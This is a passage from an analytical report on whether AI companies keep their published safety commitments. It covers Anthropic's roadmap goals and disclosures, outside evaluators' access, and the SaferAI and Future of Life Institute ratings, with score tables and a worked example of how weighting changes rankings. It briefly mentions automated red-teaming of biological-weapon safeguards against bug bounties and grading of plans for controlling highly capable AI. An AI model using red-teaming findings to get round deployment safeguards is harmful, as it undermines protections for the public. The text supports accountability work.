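Anthropic appears to have kept its duty to report, since it disclosed setbacks as well as successes. It moved the deadline for the security projects so that staff could do more urgent security work. When it closed that phase on October 19, it disclosed that it had built prototypes of highly secure research environments without matching physical security. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended.

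To judge whether it had met its red-teaming goal, Anthropic relied on 24 comparisons between its automated system and the bug bounties it ran from April to September. The system won 23 and tied one. Anthropic concluded that the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounties, which was the test it had set.

Anthropic's policy aims for internal testers to outdo "the collective abilities" of the bounty participants across the company's deployment safeguards, which is slightly broader than beating the best submission on each question. If 30 participants each found a different weakness and the automated system found only one, more serious than any of theirs, the system would win the comparison but miss 30 weaknesses. The 24 comparisons also come from only eight questions, all about biological weapons, so they provide little evidence about safeguards against cyberattacks.

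Anthropic may well have met the broader aim too. It plans to publish a more detailed account but has not set a date, and it has already removed the goal from the current roadmap. To compare the original wording with the result, readers have to look in the archive, which Anthropic links from the same page.

Anthropic's original goal was to publish an updated constitution within 90 days of changing it internally. In July it specified that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If training takes four months, the public could now wait seven months instead of three to see a change. Anthropic called this a clarification and did not say in the log whether it would have missed the earlier deadline.

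The only penalty Anthropic faces for missing a goal is damage to its reputation. GovAI notes that the company says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. This penalty can work only if outsiders read the log and can tell which goals Anthropic met, which it changed and which it dropped.

Five of Anthropic's goals are still open. Proposals on embedded evaluators and on the pace of AI development are due on December 15, 2026 and January 15, 2027, respectively. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to automate investigations of attacks and to reach its "eyes on everything" state. By July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Readers will need to know the length of the list to tell how many improvements that is.

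### Why the check often fails

It is almost impossible for a company to break a commitment that has no deadline, because it can always say that it has not finished. At best, a reader can record when the company made the promise and how long it has gone unfulfilled. A three-week delay was enough to cause a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but without a deadline, even a three-month delay would not have been a clearer breach.

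When a company changes a commitment shortly before it matters, readers need to judge its conduct under both the old and the new text. A company that complied with both lost nothing by making the change and can easily say so. If it complied only with the new text, the old commitment offered little protection.

Self-grading is harder to correct for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is. OpenAI likewise decides for itself whether safeguards are sufficient. A company can reduce this problem by publishing its test before it knows the result, which leaves it less room to adjust the standard. Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounties at least had such a test, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

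The most common obstacle is that only the company has the evidence. OpenAI's framework requires it to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, but the public cannot. OpenAI's three posts about Astra in August and September do not include what the group recommended. Even a team's existence can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

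Companies may also know about breaches that they never announce. If Anthropic confirms that it has broken its policy in a way that creates a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board, but it only "may" tell the public. OpenAI promises to investigate and correct breaches but doesn't promise to publish its findings. A company with no publicly known breaches may therefore have followed its policy, or it may not have disclosed its breaches. Anthropic's disclosures in 2024 made it look less reliable than companies that had disclosed nothing, which is unfair and gives other companies a reason not to disclose.

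### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

An outsider with enough access could settle several of these cases quickly. For example, they could check OpenAI's training logs to see when it paused, and its monitoring records to see which models it had covered. So far, most outside reviewers have had access to reports or models rather than such records.

METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, other outside reviewers assessed Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's Astra models. This access lets reviewers judge a model or an argument, but not whether the company followed its own rules while developing the model.

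Anthropic's rules for a full external review do not give reviewers a right to inspect logs or interview staff, though Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions about the risk report. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The yearly third-party check of Anthropic's procedures comes closer to what readers need, but the policy does not require the company to publish the result. Even a one-page summary of the procedures the reviewer checked and any that Anthropic had missed would be more useful to outsiders than most of what the company publishes about its compliance.

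Embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a company for a time, could go further. Anthropic says on its roadmap that it has committed to embedding them and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. As of November 24, the roadmap did not name the evaluators or describe anything Anthropic had shown them, so it is too early to say whether the company is keeping the pledge.

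OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more specific about access, but they describe what the company may show evaluators. Readers can learn what access OpenAI gave only if the evaluators publish what they requested, received and were refused.

The evaluators' independence matters as much as their access. An evaluator who depends on the company for income, or needs its permission to publish, may be slow to report a breach. Anthropic's proposal, due December 15, is supposed to cover funding, access and independence, but it will be about how governments can support such evaluators. Anthropic could meet that deadline without disclosing the terms on which its own evaluators work.

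## Scoring and comparing companies

Few readers have time to check each of a company's commitments, so many rely on ratings from outside organisations. These raters work mostly from public documents, and how they convert them into a number or letter grade can change which company ranks higher.

Two ratings cover most of the largest developers. SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, scores only the text of a company's framework. The Future of Life Institute also grades the company's conduct.

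### Scoring the text of a framework

SaferAI first released ratings on its current criteria in July 2025, as reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The full study followed in December. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks available in October 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

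- Risk identification covers whether a company lists known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, and which measurable signs would show that a model is too dangerous or a safeguard too weak.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who oversees the decisions and what outsiders learn about them.

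Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, one item is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, which for biological weapons could be a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% if it never mentions the practice and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. The higher scores are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and, for exemplary treatment, 100%. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will".

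| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
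| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. In governance it is 75%, while the median is 20%, so good provisions exist but few companies have adopted them.

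Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis the weakest dimension across the industry. Ten of the twelve companies score below 22% on it, and combining the companies' best provisions would yield only 39%. The median score for risk identification, however, is one point lower. Almost every company lacks a systematic way to look for new kinds of risk, and none states a numerical limit on the risk it will impose on society. Most also lack a clear, binding commitment to stop development if safeguards prove insufficient. Compared with SaferAI's earlier ratings, the researchers found more clauses that depend on competitors and more discretionary words such as "as appropriate".

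These figures come from a revised version of the study. In the original, Anthropic scored 35% and the combined provisions scored 52%, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

Several of the scores also apply to framework versions that companies have since replaced. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the commitment to pause, but version 3.4 is now in force. Google has updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1. OpenAI's score still applies to its current Preparedness Framework, which the company is rewriting. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta and xAI had also updated their frameworks by mid-2026, and that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Readers who need a current score can start with those July ratings.

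### Grading conduct as well

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The domains are risk assessment (the tests that companies ran on their current models), current harms (safety benchmarks, incidents and military use), existential safety (plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as humans), safety frameworks, governance and accountability (including whistleblower protection), and information sharing.

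The institute gathered system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack or anything OpenAI did with Astra.

Seven experts graded the companies: Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger, Yi Zeng, Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur. Most are academics who work on machine learning or AI governance. Each graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, a B- is worth 2.7 points, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0.

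| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
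| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The December scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The two editions are not fully comparable because the institute has since added indicators on major incidents and military use. The July edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, but the institute publishes two a year, so another may be due.

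The reviewers' most relevant finding for biology is that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute selected. Anthropic did run a planning trial with Claude Mythos Preview, so either that model was not among those selected, or the reviewers defined uplift trials more narrowly or overlooked this one. Neither rating scores biological risk separately, so a good overall grade can hide a weak treatment of it. For example, the reviewers praised Meta's threat analysis but considered its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

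#### "Weak teeth"

The institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. At Google, it is unclear who could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. At xAI, no procedure links a crossed threshold to a release decision.

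The institute advises Anthropic to restore the pause commitment it retreated from in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. One reviewer thought the retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic staff member writing in a personal capacity, had already offered a defence in February. According to the post, Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Restoring the same text would therefore achieve less than the institute's advice suggests. A pause commitment that Anthropic could not remove without the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would be worth more. The advice on thresholds is easier to follow, since a company can publish a number whatever its competitors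 do.

### Where the two ratings disagree

Five companies appear in both ratings. SaferAI ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, while the institute puts Google ahead of Meta. Google and Meta are about one percentage point apart in SaferAI's rating and two steps apart on the institute's letter scale.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta commits more clearly to modelling threats and monitoring its models after release, whereas Google relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Raters who also count research and model cards tend to rate Google higher. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

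That explanation is incomplete, because the institute's reviewers also preferred Google's framework when they graded frameworks alone. In December 2025, when the two ratings covered much the same texts, the reviewers gave Google a C+ and Meta a D+ in the frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators.

A more likely reason is that the reviewers judged the quality of the provisions. In the full report on that edition, the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for setting the trigger for its safeguards too high. SaferAI's method cannot detect this fault because it gives credit for defining a threshold, even one so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

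SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be, because SaferAI gave the institute its evidence on frameworks.

Conduct affects xAI's result more. The institute ranks it fifth in the frameworks domain, ahead of four companies that have no published framework. Overall it ranks seventh, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, partly because reviewers gave it a failing grade on current harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. The overall ranking is more useful for deciding whether to trust the company, though the domain ranking is the one to use when judging its framework.

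### How weights change the order

Suppose a rater scores two invented companies, Alder and Birch, on commitment (how much the company has promised), disclosure (how much it publishes about its risks), and record (the share of its past promises that it kept). Alder promises a great deal but keeps few of its promises, while Birch promises less and keeps most of them.

| | Commitment | Disclosure | Record | Equal weights | Half the weight on commitment | Half the weight on record |
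|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Birch | 40 | 50 | 75 | 55 | 51.25 | 60 |

Alder scores higher than Birch when the three criteria have equal weight, and its lead grows if commitment counts for half. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, Birch scores higher when record counts for more than 40%. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and no calculation can show which weights are right. A legislator who wants to know what a regulator could enforce might reasonably emphasise commitment, while a customer might care more about record.

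Missing evidence can have the same effect. Suppose Birch made eight promises, kept six, and left no evidence about the other two. Its record is 75 if the rater counts those two as broken, but 100 if the rater leaves them out. In the second case, Birch would score 63.3 with equal weights and beat Alder. Many real commitments are judged "not verifiable", so raters should state how they treat them.

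Modest changes in the weights would alter SaferAI's ranking. If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.3%. If treatment counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google would overtake Meta by 21.8% to 21.0%. Similar changes would not bring Cohere or Naver near the top. The broad groups in the ranking are therefore much more reliable than the order within them.

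### How far the graders can be trusted

At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This process helps make the scores consistent, but it does not show whether four people working separately would have reached similar results. A reviewer who would have given 25% independently may accept a score of 50% after seeing it. But SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, in more than 100,000 words, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the reasons for it.

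SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and the researchers disclose this. People who helped to draft a framework are likely to know what their own organisation rewards, so G42's score needs an outside check more than the others do, though G42 may well deserve its place.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed. Small changes in its results are probably meaningless. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. If five reviewers graded each domain, one of them lowering one grade from C+ to C would reduce the overall score by

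0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01.

Three such decisions would account for the whole fall. The institute's report gives the result as a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though reviewers in the second criticised the company for weakening its most important commitment. They may have thought that the new risk reports and outside reviews made up for this. A new reviewer had also joined the panel, which alone could have moved the average. The institute could help readers distinguish these explanations by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

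*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading frameworks in six quality tiers, but says that graders might struggle to tell the tiers apart and that many criteria are hard to measure objectively. It weights all criteria equally, though it notes that some probably matter more than others. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against the UK government's 2023 guide, it published its spreadsheet so that readers who disagreed could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

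News reports can also introduce errors. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated story about the July index, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their actual positions.

### Objections to scoring frameworks

#### Scores reward wording

A company can raise its SaferAI score by changing "may" to "will", without changing its practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that promise a lot and follow through poorly. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

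They reply that a framework is supposed to contain commitments, and that outsiders can't check a vague one. This argument is persuasive now that California can fine a company for departing from its own framework. A high score is therefore decent evidence of how much a company can be held to, but poor evidence that its models are safe.

If the outside auditors promised under the White House accord publish their findings, raters could later score companies on whether they followed their frameworks, not just on how the frameworks are worded.

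#### The criteria come from other industries

It may be unfair to mark a company down for not stating a probability of disaster that it cannot estimate well. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how reactors fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI and biological weapons. Differences in scope are a related problem. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus only on catastrophes, so both companies were likely to do badly on criteria written for catastrophic risk.

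Stelling and colleagues say they chose a demanding standard to show how far companies are from the norms of other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI developers need to plan further ahead than those industries did, because aviation could learn from a series of limited accidents, while a global pandemic might leave no such opportunity.

The combined score of 54% is a stronger reply than either argument because it includes only provisions that at least one AI company has already written. Anthropic could therefore gain about 20 points without adopting any practices from nuclear plants. The remaining 46 points are more open to dispute. A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing the standard behind it. The best company in the Leverhulme Centre's assessment met 82% of the practices in the government's guide, compared with Anthropic's 34% here, and the different standards probably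 explain much of the gap.

#### Some graders also campaign

The Future of Life Institute both grades companies and campaigns on AI risk. Its press release for the December edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, highlighted a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Endorsing that statement is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and answering the institute's own survey is another. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, or up to 0.14 points. That would still leave Mistral with a failing grade, but it is more than enough to move OpenAI between a C and a C+.

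One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also averages their grades and publishes the evidence they saw, so one strict grader has limited influence. People who study a danger closely often form strong views about it, and excluding all of them would make the panel less expert. But the institute should drop the two indicators about its own survey and the statement, which aren't needed to judge how a company handles risk.

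#### One standard may not suit every company

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but it had not answered the survey. His reply explains why the reviewers had little evidence, but it does not address Mistral's point. Some indicators give credit for safeguards such as monitoring and account bans, which a company cannot rely on if it releases its weights. However, such a company can still publish a safety framework and test for biological risk before release.

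Chinese companies have a better case for objecting to their scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) acknowledged that it scores norms such as self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. The institute now briefs reviewers on Chinese law. A low grade for DeepSeek still shows that the company publishes little for outsiders to judge it by, but it is weaker evidence that the company takes few precautions.

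Testing models directly avoids some of these difficulties because the results do not depend on how much a company publishes or how its lawyers phrase a promise. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst. Such tests cover a model's behaviour but not the company's plans for a more dangerous model.
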